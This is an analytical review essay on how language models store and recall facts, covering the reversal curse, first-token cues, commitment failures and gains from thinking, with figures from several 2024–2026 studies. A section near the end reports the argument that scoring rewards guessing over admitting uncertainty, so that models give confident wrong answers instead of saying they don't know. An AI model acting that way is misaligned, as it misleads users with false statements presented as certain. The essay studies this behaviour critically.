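About a quarter of GPT-5's failures on stored facts involve only the direct questions. In those cases, GPT-5 can identify the subject when given the object but not the object when given the subject, which is the opposite of the reversal curse. One possible reason is that "direct" refers to the order of the two entities in a single Wikipedia passage, and other texts may mention them in the opposite order.

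Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions remained harder than direct ones in two checks. The storage tests ask for the object, so including only encoded facts could favour direct questions. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on all facts. They also compared questions with the same type of answer, since a date may be harder to produce than a band's name.

When the models had four options to choose from, however, the disadvantage disappeared. Nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues reason that a model with no link from the object back to the subject would struggle with or without options. Since the models could pick the right subject, the researchers conclude that the link exists and that the "reversal curse" is a failure to recall it.

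### What picking the right option shows

The options may simply make the reverse questions easier to guess. A model that picked at random would have a 25% chance of being right on each attempt, and would pass only about 3% of questions, because passing takes at least five right answers out of eight. But a model that doesn't know the answer may still prefer the same option every time. It would then pass about one question in four, and more if it could rule out some options. In the reverse question about Love and Money, for example, it could rule out Friends Again, which the question names, and have a one-in-three chance.

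The study's method makes such cases likely. The prompt for writing the options suggests taking wrong answers from the Wikipedia passage, and the reverse questions often include details from the same passage. The direct questions have their own shortcuts, so it isn't obvious which direction benefits more, and neither of the researchers' checks addresses this.

The existing data could show whether the reverse options are easier to guess. Gemma 3 1B had not encoded 85% of the facts, so its multiple-choice answers on those facts are mostly guesses. If it does better on the reverse versions than on the direct ones, the reverse options are easier. A more targeted test would be to remove the object from the reverse question, leaving "Which band did a bassist form with three former members of Friends Again?", and measure how often models still choose correctly.

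A more serious problem is that a model may be able to answer correctly from what it knows without a link from the object to the subject. Given the name "Love and Money", it can recall that the band's bassist was Bobby Paterson and match him with the name in the question. This uses only the direction in which Wikipedia states the fact. An open reverse question doesn't supply the band's name, so the model can't start from the band.

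Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found good evidence that models do this. They fine-tuned six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on Berglund's invented celebrities and tested them with and without four answer options. The table shows the range of accuracy across the models.

| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
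| Name, then description | Description | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name, then description | Name | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | Description | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description, then name | Name | 85–94% | 22–31% |

The second row resembles the finding on WikiProfile, because models that almost never produced the name could usually pick it out. The models in the last row could name the person from the description about nine times in ten, but their accuracy fell to roughly chance when the question included four names to choose from.

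Lin and colleagues attribute both results to the models' habit of starting from names when recalling facts. When they asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in 70–100% of cases. Starting from the name works if the training text put the name first. If the text put the description first, the model can't recall the description from the name, and it may attach the description to the wrong person. A model that only remembered which names and descriptions had appeared together should have done well in both cases.

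If models handle WikiProfile in the same way, the gap between direct and reverse questions should vanish when options are present. A direct question names the subject, and a multiple-choice reverse question lists it among the options, so the model can start from the subject in both cases. The multiple-choice result would then show that the model has stored the fact in one direction, which the storage test had already shown, but not that it has a link in the other direction.

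### Whether the reverse link exists at all

Research on models' internals also suggests that the two directions are separate. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary training with methods that hide words and make the model fill them in from the text on both sides. In tests on invented celebrities, models trained the ordinary way answered almost no reversed questions correctly. The two methods that hide words reached 86.4% accuracy with BERT, an older model, and 45.0% with Gemma 3 4B. When the researchers stopped hiding the subject, so that the model never had to predict it from the rest of the sentence, accuracy fell to zero.

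Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states for a fact and for its reverse. These states were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't distinguish such pairs from certain pairs of different facts. They conclude that even models that can answer in both directions seem to store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, but acknowledge that their classifier could have missed a more complicated connection.

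A theorem in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) also supports this. In a much simplified model, training on facts in one direction leaves the weights needed for the other direction at zero.

These models are far smaller than GPT-5, which has probably seen many of the WikiProfile facts in both orders and may store both links. But if the training text states a fact in only one order, the model may have no reverse link to recall. Calderon and colleagues would still classify this as a recall failure, because they define a fact without regard to direction and test storage in only one direction. So whether the reversal curse is a recall problem depends partly on how a fact is defined. A model that lacks the reverse link, rather than failing to recall it, may need training to predict the subject from the object.

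Direction can affect recognition too. He et al. asked models yes-or-no questions about relations that hold equally in both directions, such as being siblings or twin towns. OLMo 2 13B accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. Overall, models were more likely to accept a statement when a frequently mentioned entity came before a rarely mentioned one than when the order was reversed. The researchers found no significant difference when both entities were common.

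Both names were in the question, so by Calderon and colleagues' reasoning the order should not have mattered. The subjects and objects in WikiProfile also often differ in fame, so some of the apparent effect of direction could be due to frequency.

### Recognising a fact before being able to produce it

Models may also recognise facts they have only partly learned. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught 150 invented facts to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. As training went on, they tested whether each model could produce the answers, accept correct ones and reject false ones. Every model learned to judge answers before it could produce them. With more training, the gap between the two abilities usually closed.

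The researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the original answers in the training text with new ones. The models then produced the new answers but accepted both old and new as correct. Recognising an answer is therefore weak evidence that a model can use the fact.

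Leading models show a similar gap. GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score for 50% of basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones, an average of 84%. These raw figures exaggerate the difference, because guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost never produce a correct score. Assuming GPT 5.4 guessed whenever it didn't recognise a score, it recognised about 68%, still clearly more than the 50% it could produce. More reasoning effort did not close the gap.

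The size of the gap depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song had held a certain place in the American pop chart in a particular week. Models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same place a week earlier or later. Multiple-choice scores on WikiProfile likewise depend on the wrong options that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, which may be closer to the truth for some questions than for others.

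The comparison of share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers suggests why the gap exists. For events with little coverage, models could neither produce nor recognise the answer. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with even more they could also produce it. Coverage here is only an estimate based on the topic and year, but the order matches the controlled experiments.

This offers a simpler explanation for both patterns that Calderon and colleagues found. Rare facts appear less often in training text, and many facts probably appear less often in the reverse order. In either case, the model may have learned enough to recognise the answer, or to supply it after a long passage, but not enough to produce it from a short question. Many of the "lost keys" may therefore be facts that the model has half learned.

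### Changes of wording

Changing the wording of a question made no detectable difference. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that follow Wikipedia's wording with more conversational versions. They did this for four types of question (direct and reverse, each open and multiple-choice) in each of the thirteen models, with and without thinking, for a total of $4\times13\times2=104$ tests. None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

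The correction is strict. If only one of the 104 comparisons reflected a real difference, its p-value would have to be below about 0.0001 to count as significant. For a model that passes about 80% of the questions, that requires a gap of nearly five percentage points, if the test treats the two sets of answers as separate samples. The test could therefore have missed smaller effects.

The range of wordings is also narrow. Gemini wrote both versions, which ask for the same thing, and the conversational one must keep all the details needed to identify the answer. For example, "Who was the bassist that formed the band" is close to "What is the name of the bassist who formed the band". The result doesn't cover misspelled questions, questions in other languages or facts that a model needs during a longer task.

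It does conflict with the general explanation in Calderon and colleagues' blog post, which says that recall becomes harder when a question departs from the "context, phrasing, or ordering" in which the fact appeared in training. Their results support this for context and, with the reservations above, for order, but they tested for an effect of phrasing and didn't find one.

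## How a failed recall becomes a confident wrong answer

A model that fails to recall a fact could write "I don't know", but models rarely did this on WikiProfile. When they missed the right answer, they nearly always gave a false one. Calderon and colleagues explain why the right answer is missing, but not why the model gives a false one in its place.

Part of the reason is that the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so whatever probability the right answer loses must go to something else. The study's instruction to give only the answer makes a refusal unlikely, so most of the lost probability goes to other names of the right kind. A model asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk will start to write the name of some band. Once it has written "The Stone", "Roses" is almost certain to follow, because each later token depends on the ones before it. The finished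 answer looks the same whether the model gave its first token a probability of 0.35 or 0.95.

### Supplying the start of the answer

Sok and colleagues measured how much depends on that first token. They asked their 16 open models roughly 12,000 questions from three English quiz sets, always taking the most probable next token. They then repeated each question with the first token of the correct answer already in place. Every correct answer was at least two tokens long, so the model still had to produce the rest.

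This cue corrected from 21.6% of errors in the smallest Gemma 3, with 270 million parameters, to 48.6% in Llama 3.2 3B. The cue also made some right answers wrong, perhaps because the model would have begun with a different accepted name. The share of right answers lost ranged from 4% in the largest Llama to 37% in the smallest Gemma, but every model gained more than three right answers for each one it lost.

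The gain depends on the first token being correct. A random first token lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on average, and a plausible but wrong one lowered it by 7–15 points in two Llama models. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", made almost no difference in the one model tested with it. The correct token also helped every model in all seven languages tested. It helped least in Arabic and Russian, where the first token is often a single letter and gives less information about the answer.

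The researchers also checked how highly each model had ranked the right first token before they supplied it. The table shows the average results across the 16 models.

| Rank of the right first token | Share of errors | Corrected by the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6% |
| 2–5 | 22% | 66% |
| 6–50 | 30% | 51% |
| 51–1,000 | 27% | 38% |
| Below 1,000 | 14% | 30% |

In about a fifth of the errors, the correct start of the answer was among the model's next few choices, and the cue corrected most of these errors. In 41% of errors, the correct start ranked below fiftieth, so the model would hardly ever have written it without the cue. The cue still corrected about a third of those errors. Either the models had stored many of these facts but could not start the answer, or the cue gave the answer away.

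### Whether the cue is only a hint

A cue can work only as a hint, such as when the letter "P" lets a model guess Paris as an Olympic host. First tokens in English average three to four characters, so they often reveal more than the first letter.

To separate the effect of the hint from what the model already stores, Sok and colleagues used each starting token once as the right start to an answer and once as a wrong one. For two questions whose answers are Paris and London, for example, they tested each question with both "P" and "L". They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a place or a date, and compared cases in which the model had given the two starts similar probabilities (within a factor of about 2.7). They used only questions for which the right start was outside the model's leading candidates, because the cue is most likely to work purely as a hint in those cases.

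The four models in this test often changed their original answer to follow the cue, in 60–83% of cases after the right start and 63–89% after the wrong one. But they continued the right start more confidently, with less uncertainty about each following token, in 60% of cases for Gemma 3 12B, 65–67% for the two Llama models, and a figure in between for Qwen 2.5 7B. If the cue worked only as a hint, the figure should have been about 50%.

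The effect is real but modest. If a model either recognises the right start or has no preference, a figure of 60% means that it recognised the right start in a fifth of cases, and 67% means a third. Partial knowledge might produce some of this preference. A model that knows only that a film is French may continue the start of a French director's name more smoothly than the start of an Italian one. Matching the probabilities of the first tokens should remove much of this influence, but the whole names can still differ in plausibility.

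Sok and colleagues also report that step-by-step reasoning reached many of the same answers. Given 16 attempts with reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. Sok and colleagues say the Google study counts a fact as stored if such attempts succeed, but Calderon and colleagues tested storage only with thinking off. The overlap makes it more likely that these facts were within the model's reach, but it doesn't prove that the model had stored them.

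### Why nobody can use the cue as a remedy

Only someone who already knows the answer can supply its first token. Sok and colleagues tried to remove this requirement by having Llama 3.1 8B answer each question 36 times, starting once with each letter and digit. For 64% of the questions, at least one of the 36 answers was right. But when the researchers used the model's own probabilities to choose among them, accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.2%. Beam search, a standard method that keeps several partial answers and compares them at each step, did slightly better at 53.0%.

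When the model's original answer began with the wrong character, it continued from the right character more confidently than from a typical alternative 83% of the time. It continued from the right character more confidently than from its own wrong choice only 40% of the time. Comparing confidence can therefore often distinguish the right start from an arbitrary wrong one, but not from the model's original mistake, because the model already favours it.

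Getting the first token right doesn't always make the full answer right, either. In a separate experiment, Sok and colleagues edited the models' internal state as the answer began. This produced the right first token in 83–93% of failures but the right full answer in only 31–38%. The remaining tokens depend on later steps, which a single edit doesn't control.

### How a wrong answer beats a right one

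The right answer can lose even when the model gives it a good deal of probability. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured how often this happens. For each question they took the set $S$ of tokens that could begin any accepted form of the right answer, and added up their probabilities:

$$P_{\text{mass}}=\sum_{v\in S}p_\theta(v\mid\text{question}).$$

In one of the paper's examples, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens that could begin it had a combined probability of 0.50, split among "Saint" (0.24), "C" (0.13), "St" (0.12) and a few others. The most probable single token was "Mos", as in Moscow, at 0.31. Software that always picks the most probable token will therefore start a wrong answer, even though the right answer had a higher total probability.

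This kind of split can't explain the failures on WikiProfile, because Calderon and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1. At that setting, the model would start the cathedral's name half the time, no matter how many spellings shared the probability.

Yeom and colleagues called an error a commitment failure if $P_{\text{mass}}$ was at least 0.2. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family. Its last two columns cover only cases where the model's first token could not have begun the right answer.

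| Model | Commitment failures, share of errors | Wrong from the first token, share of errors | Average probability of that wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 16% | 2.9% | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41% | 6.0% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16% | 3.3% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 10.2% | 0.49 |

The paper's headline range of 16–47% is weak evidence that the models had stored the answers. In about 80% of these cases, the model began with a suitable token but then gave a wrong answer, for example writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is little evidence that the model had stored "Adam Smith", because it may have been generating Levine's name from the start.

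Some of these errors may also be right answers that were marked wrong. Yeom and colleagues marked an answer wrong unless it contained a listed form of the right one, and Llama 3.1 70B got 45% of their questions right. Sok and colleagues drew on the same two quiz sets but had a language model grade the answers, and the same Llama model scored 91% on one set and 54% on the other. Different prompts and samples of questions could explain part of this gap. But right answers in an unlisted form would tend to begin with a suitable token and so inflate the headline range. The share of errors that went wrong from the first token, 3–10%, is the safer figure.

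Among all questions with a $P_{\text{mass}}$ of at least 0.2, larger models answered a smaller share wrongly. The share was 50% for Llama 3.2 1B and 38% for Llama 3.1 70B, and it fell from 69% to 43% between the smaller and larger Qwen models. The paper also concludes that larger models fail more often on what they know, but that comparison leaves out the questions the models got right. Commitment failures make up a larger share of a large model's errors mainly because it makes fewer errors of other kinds. The lower error rates fit the WikiProfile results, in which larger models usually recalled a larger share of their stored facts.

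The reason a wrong token gets more probability than the right answer changes with model size. In the small models, it is often that the right answer's probability is split among several spellings. In the two largest, a single spelling usually has nearly all of that probability, but the wrong token still has about one and a half times as much. When the researchers grouped the spellings of each answer before choosing, this corrected only about 2% of the cases that these two models had got wrong from the first token.

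Yeom and colleagues attribute the growing probability of these wrong tokens to instruction tuning. In versions of the models without it, the wrong token's probability stayed near 0.30 at every model size. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those versions often write a few filler words before they answer, so their first token may not be a choice of answer. Still, if instruction tuning does concentrate probability on one candidate, it will make both right and wrong answers look more certain.

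### Why models guess instead of declining

A model that gives one band a probability of 0.3 and another 0.45 could say that it is unsure. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that it doesn't because developers train and score models in ways that reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. They compare the models to students who guess on hard exam questions.

The incentive follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and takes off $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. A guess that is right with probability $p$ earns on average

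$$p-\lambda(1-p),$$

which beats declining whenever $p>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Most tests take nothing off for a wrong answer, so $\lambda=0$ and any guess with a chance of being right beats "I don't know". If a wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, guessing would pay only above 50%.

This matters when recall fails. Suppose a model that has stored the fact about Oasis gives "The Stone Roses" a probability of 0.45 when asked about the Boardwalk, and "Oasis" 0.30. If those probabilities are accurate, the model scores best on an ordinary test by always answering "The Stone Roses", which earns 0.45 points on average, while declining earns none. Training that pushes up such scores will therefore teach the model to state its most probable answer, even when its own probabilities make that answer more likely to be wrong than right. With $\lambda=1$, the same guess would lose 0.1 points on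 average, so declining would be better.

Poor recall leaves the right answer with too little probability, and the scoring discourages the model from declining to answer. Better recall would replace the false answer with the true one. If only the scoring improved, the model still wouldn't recall the fact, but it might say it doesn't know instead of giving a false answer.

Scoring can't be the whole cause, because models produce falsehoods before any post-training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a model that predicts text well should state some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. ("Calibrated" means that the model's probabilities match how often it is right.) Their 2025 paper with OpenAI colleagues traces such errors to cases where a model can't distinguish false statements from facts. Failed recall adds more errors, on facts the model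 might have recognized if shown the right answer.

WikiProfile discourages refusals, so it can't test the argument about incentives. Xia and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word. In one version of the task, a model could also reply that it didn't know the word, or that it knew the word but couldn't retrieve it. On 1,503 English definitions, Gemma 3 27B gave the second reply 4 times and Mistral 7B gave it 1,468 times. The number of words that a model recognised but couldn't produce varied far less, from 132 to 521 across 14 models. How often a model reports a failed recall therefore depends much more on the model family than on how often its recall fails. Differences in post-training are a likely cause, though the experiment doesn't show which part of post-training matters.

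Variation among a model's answers can also reveal failures that its stated confidence does not. When Xia and colleagues drew 20 answers to each definition, the answers varied more for a randomly chosen failure than for a randomly chosen success 73–81% of the time. The models' own ratings, from 0 to 100, of how sure they were of recognising the word separated failures from successes little better than chance, at 50–59%. A reader who sees only one answer cannot see this variation.

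### The comparison with the tip of the tongue

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can't say it, but they feel that they know it and can often guess its first letter. Two papers from November 2026 test how closely language models resemble people in this state.

Xia and colleagues found a strong resemblance in one respect. They took words that six models had failed to produce in 21 attempts and gave the models the first letter, or the first character in Chinese. The models then produced 62% of the English words and 34% of the Chinese ones. Another 20 attempts without this hint yielded only 11% and 4.5%, and a wrong letter yielded even less. The models may have found some of these words by searching for any word that fit the clues, rather than by retrieving them.

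The effect did not carry over to facts. The same hint led to the correct answer on only 2% of 300 items that weren't about vocabulary, including arithmetic. This seems to conflict with Sok and colleagues' finding that a first token corrected 40–50% of errors in most of their models. Differences in method could explain the gap, since Xia and colleagues kept only items that a model had failed 21 times, and a letter often reveals less than a token. But the result is a reason not to treat failing to recall a fact and failing to recall a word as the same problem.

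The comparison with people is weakest for the feeling of knowing. Models were about as likely to report that a word was on the tip of the tongue when they couldn't recognise it as when they could. A person in that state usually stops and searches, whereas a model tends to write a different word. Xia and colleagues didn't test people on the same definitions, so they can't say how large the difference is.

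Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, examined the internal states of three small models as they read descriptions of 200 everyday objects, to test whether those states were as consistent for objects the models couldn't name as for those they could. Phi-3-mini's states were about equally consistent in both cases. SmolLM2's were less consistent for objects it couldn't name, though the difference didn't hold up in every check. Qwen2 0.5B gave too few cases to judge.

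Cárdenas Piepereit also points out that standard theories of human speech have a separate stage for retrieving a word's form, where the tip-of-the-tongue state is thought to arise. A language model has no such stage. People and models can both fail to name something they can pick out from a description, but not necessarily for the same reason.

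## Recovering facts by letting the model think first

Letting GPT-5 think before it answers recovers nearly two-thirds of the facts it has encoded but can't recall directly. Across the seven models trained to think, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40–65% of such facts. It helped much less with facts that a model had not encoded. The table shows the share for each group, calculated from the study's knowledge profiles.

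| Model | How it thinks | Share of encoded but unrecalled facts recovered | Share of unencoded facts that became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Trained | 64% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Trained | 58% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Trained | 53% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini | Trained | 52% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | Trained | 50% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trained | 42% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trained | 42% | 6% |
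| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 34% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Prompted | 21% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Prompted | 11% | 1% |

(For unencoded facts, the paper gives the range as 5–15% in one place, 5–20% in another and "less than 20%" in a third. The profiles put it at 4–19% for the models trained to think.)

For the best models, the last column is based on very few facts. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40, and thinking helped it with about six of them.

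The models would probably have recovered some of these facts even without thinking, because a model that narrowly failed a question once might pass on a second set of answers. Testing the models twice with thinking turned off would show how much of the 40–65% is chance, but the researchers don't report such a control.

Chance is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because thinking also raises ordinary accuracy on other tests. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) compared three open models with and without their usual reasoning. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B got 45.2% right without reasoning and 60.1% with it. On Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 30.7%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained less than one point on each test.

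### Rare facts and reverse questions

Thinking added the most percentage points where recall without thinking was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for the least-viewed Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points for the most-viewed ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between the two from 9 points to 2. The gap between popular and rare facts narrowed in eight of the thirteen models, and the gap between direct and reverse questions narrowed in nine. Neither gap narrowed in the Gemma 3 models.

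These gains are larger partly because there was more room for improvement. Thinking recovered about 55% of Gemini 3 Pro's failures on rare facts and 73% of those on popular ones, so a rare fact that the model can't recall without thinking is still harder to recover than a popular one. For GPT-5, thinking recovered about 70% of failures on direct questions and 73% of those on reverse ones, so the direction of the question made little difference by this measure.

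Thinking may help a model answer reverse questions by letting it turn them around. Asked which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, the model can list bands those musicians went on to form, then recall the bassist of each. It then only has to recall the fact from band to bassist, the direction in which Wikipedia states it, as it does when a multiple-choice question lists the bands. The narrower gap between direct and reverse questions is therefore weak evidence that the model has a link from Paterson to Love and Money.

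### Three explanations for the gain

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps with such simple facts:

- *More varied answers.* Without thinking, a model might name the same wrong venue for Oasis's first show eight times out of eight. With thinking, it might name several venues and be right twice. It would then be more likely to give at least one right answer, but it still wouldn't be reliable.
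- *Inference.* The model might work out the venue from other things it knows about Oasis and Manchester. This doesn't require it to have stored the venue, so thinking should also help with facts that the model hasn't encoded.
- *Easier recall.* The text that the model writes, or the extra computation involved in writing it, might help it reach a fact it has stored. This can work only for encoded facts, and it should make the model right more consistently.

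To test whether more varied answers could explain the gain, the researchers measured how consistently each model was right. Suppose a model gives $k$ right answers to a question out of $n=8$. They estimated the probability that a new set of eight would contain at least a share $p$ of right answers:

$$\hat P=\sum_{j=\lceil pn\rceil}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{n-j}.$$

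A question counted as reaching level $p$ if the formula gave a value above 0.5. For a question with five right answers out of eight, the formula gives 0.65 for five or more and 0.37 for six or more, so the question reaches five-eighths but no higher. With eight answers, the formula always gives the same result as counting the questions with at least $pn$ right answers.

More varied answers should increase the number of questions that a model gets right at least once, but not the number that it gets right almost every time. With thinking, every model compared got more questions right at least once. Six of the models trained to think, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, also got more questions right almost every time, so greater variety can't be the main reason for their gains.

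The Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, which think only when prompted, showed the opposite pattern. When prompted to think step by step, they gave at least one right answer to more questions but were consistently right on fewer. GPT-4.1 became slightly more consistent. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may need training in how to think before thinking improves its recall. They call the evidence suggestive because the model families also differ in size, data and other training.

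### Why inference remains possible

Consistent answers don't show whether thinking helps a model recall a fact or infer it, since a model can make a sound inference every time. The researchers instead argue against inference on the grounds that thinking helped mostly with encoded facts and that simple facts don't require complex deduction. They acknowledge that inference would also produce some of the contrast between encoded and unencoded facts. A model that hasn't stored where a band first played may know little else about the band to reason from.

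The models probably do infer some answers, because thinking led to right answers on some facts they had not encoded, including 17% of such facts for GPT-5. Thinking also recovered 64% of the encoded facts that GPT-5 couldn't recall directly. If inference worked equally often on those facts, it would explain about a quarter of the recoveries. The true share could be larger, because a model usually knows more about the subjects of facts it has encoded, or smaller, because the tests may have missed some facts that GPT-5 had encoded.

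In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that thinking doesn't work mainly by inference. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen3-32B, all of which can run with thinking on or off. The SimpleQA Verified benchmark labels questions that need reasoning or several steps. If thinking worked mainly by inference, it should help more with those questions than with the rest, but the researchers found no sign that it did. The test is weak because few questions carry the labels, and a model may also use inference on a question that doesn't require it.

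Two of the paper's authors, Gekhman and Ofek, also worked on the WikiProfile study. This time they and their colleagues asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates such as "Who is the author of" followed by a book's title. They drew 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If $c$ of the 100 answers are right, the standard estimate is

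$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{100-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{100}{k}.$$

Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both tests, and the gap often widened as $k$ grew. The score nearly doubled in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking gives models access to answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it.

More varied answers would also produce a high pass@k. A model that guesses a different year each time will often hit the right one within 100 attempts, even if it hasn't stored the date. Single-answer results, and the experiments that change what the model has written before it answers, are better evidence about recall.

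### Thinking with no content

A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before it starts its answer. If it writes other text first, it makes an extra pass for every token, and later passes can use the results of earlier ones. Thinking might therefore help even if the text contains no useful information.

To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and then had the model answer the question. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

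The filler's extra length must have helped, beyond any effect of having thinking mode on. When the researchers inserted the sentence only once in the same mode, the model did consistently worse than with the longer filler.

When asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. In its reasoning, it only restated the question and described a search it couldn't carry out. It also answered 2018 with long filler, but answered incorrectly with a single "Let me think." Because a guess could easily land on a neighbouring year, this example illustrates the effect but is weak evidence for it.

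On SimpleQA Verified, adding filler improved performance until the input was about 2,000 tokens long, but performance declined steadily at lengths from about 4,000 to 16,000. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two large open models, which answered more questions that combine a fact with arithmetic when meaningless filler came before the answer.

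Filler never matched real thinking on pass@k, but it came close on single answers. With its normal reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 27.9% right on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, excluding 25 and 39 questions respectively. Regardless of how the model did on the excluded questions, filler must have produced roughly 60–85% of the gain from thinking on SimpleQA Verified and at least three-quarters of it on EntityQuestions. Much of the benefit users see from thinking may therefore depend little on what the model writes.

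### Supplying only the related facts

The content of the reasoning also matters. Gekhman and colleagues noticed that when Gemini 2.5 Flash thought about simple questions, it tended to list possible answers, describe a search or mention related facts, and rarely wrote out a logical argument. They suspected that the related facts made the answer easier to recall, an effect they call *factual priming*.

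To test this, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the facts from each piece of reasoning. They then used language models to remove facts that only repeated the question and any statement that gave away the answer. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the remaining list either as extra text in the prompt with thinking off, or in place of its own reasoning with thinking on. For comparison, they repeated both tests with meaningless text of about the same length.

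For example, when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, the model incorrectly answered "Jitari Malla". When allowed to think, it listed all ten kings and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the statement about the tenth king and gave the model the other facts as context, with thinking turned off. It again answered correctly. When they supplied filler instead, it named the seventh king.

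In both tests, the facts led to a much higher pass@k than filler of similar length and recovered most of the benefit of thinking. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with the list of facts worked as well as the full reasoning and used far fewer tokens. In *Thinking to recall*, a June post on Google's research blog, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) call the list of earlier kings a "semantic warm-up".

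The Nepal example is also consistent with inference. Once a model has the first nine kings in order, it can identify the tenth by recalling who came after the ninth, which is a different fact from who was tenth. Whether it recalls or infers the answer, the model uses something it has stored, but that may not be the fact the question asks for.

The lists may also contain indirect clues. The model wrote them while working towards an answer, and the main filter removed a mention of the answer only if it connected the answer to the question. The researchers therefore tried a stricter filter that removed every fact containing the answer. The benefit shrank, but the facts still helped considerably more than filler. (The blog post says that the filter removed explicit mentions of the answer, which describes the stricter version rather than the one behind the main results.)

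Gekhman and colleagues write that factual priming drives "the majority of reasoning gains". Their results support this for pass@k but don't establish it for single answers, where filler alone produced most of the gain.

### When the reasoning contains a false fact

If related facts help a model recall an answer, false ones may mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning by having another copy of the model look up each one with a search engine. They then compared reasoning that had only correct facts with reasoning that had at least one false fact.

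| Test | Right answers after correct facts only | Right answers after at least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These figures exaggerate the effect, because a model is more likely to make mistakes in both its reasoning and its answer when a question is hard. The researchers therefore compared the two kinds of reasoning within each question. They included only questions with at least ten examples of each kind, and left out those that the model always or never got right. They plotted each question's share of right answers after false facts against its share after correct facts, then fitted a line. The slope would be 1 if false facts made no difference, but it was 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

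If the slope of 0.84 is a simple proportion, a question the model answers correctly 50% of the time after correct facts is one it would answer correctly 42% of the time after a false one. On that reading, false facts would explain less than half of the 15-point difference on SimpleQA Verified and about a quarter of the difference on EntityQuestions. Most of the rest would come from the difficulty of the questions.

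Even the smaller estimate may be too high. A share based on as few as ten answers contains a lot of random error, and random error in the horizontal-axis values flattens a fitted line. The slope could therefore fall somewhat below 1 even if false facts did no harm. The average difference per question would be a better measure.

The fact-checking also adds some uncertainty. The researchers instructed the checker to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so some obscure but true facts may have counted as false. They checked 20 of its labels by hand and found no mistakes, but with such a small sample, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

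The comparison also doesn't show that a false statement causes the wrong answer. If the model is already likely to name the wrong person, that could lead it to write false statements and then give the wrong answer, without the statements affecting the answer. Inserting false statements into otherwise correct reasoning would directly test whether they cause wrong answers.

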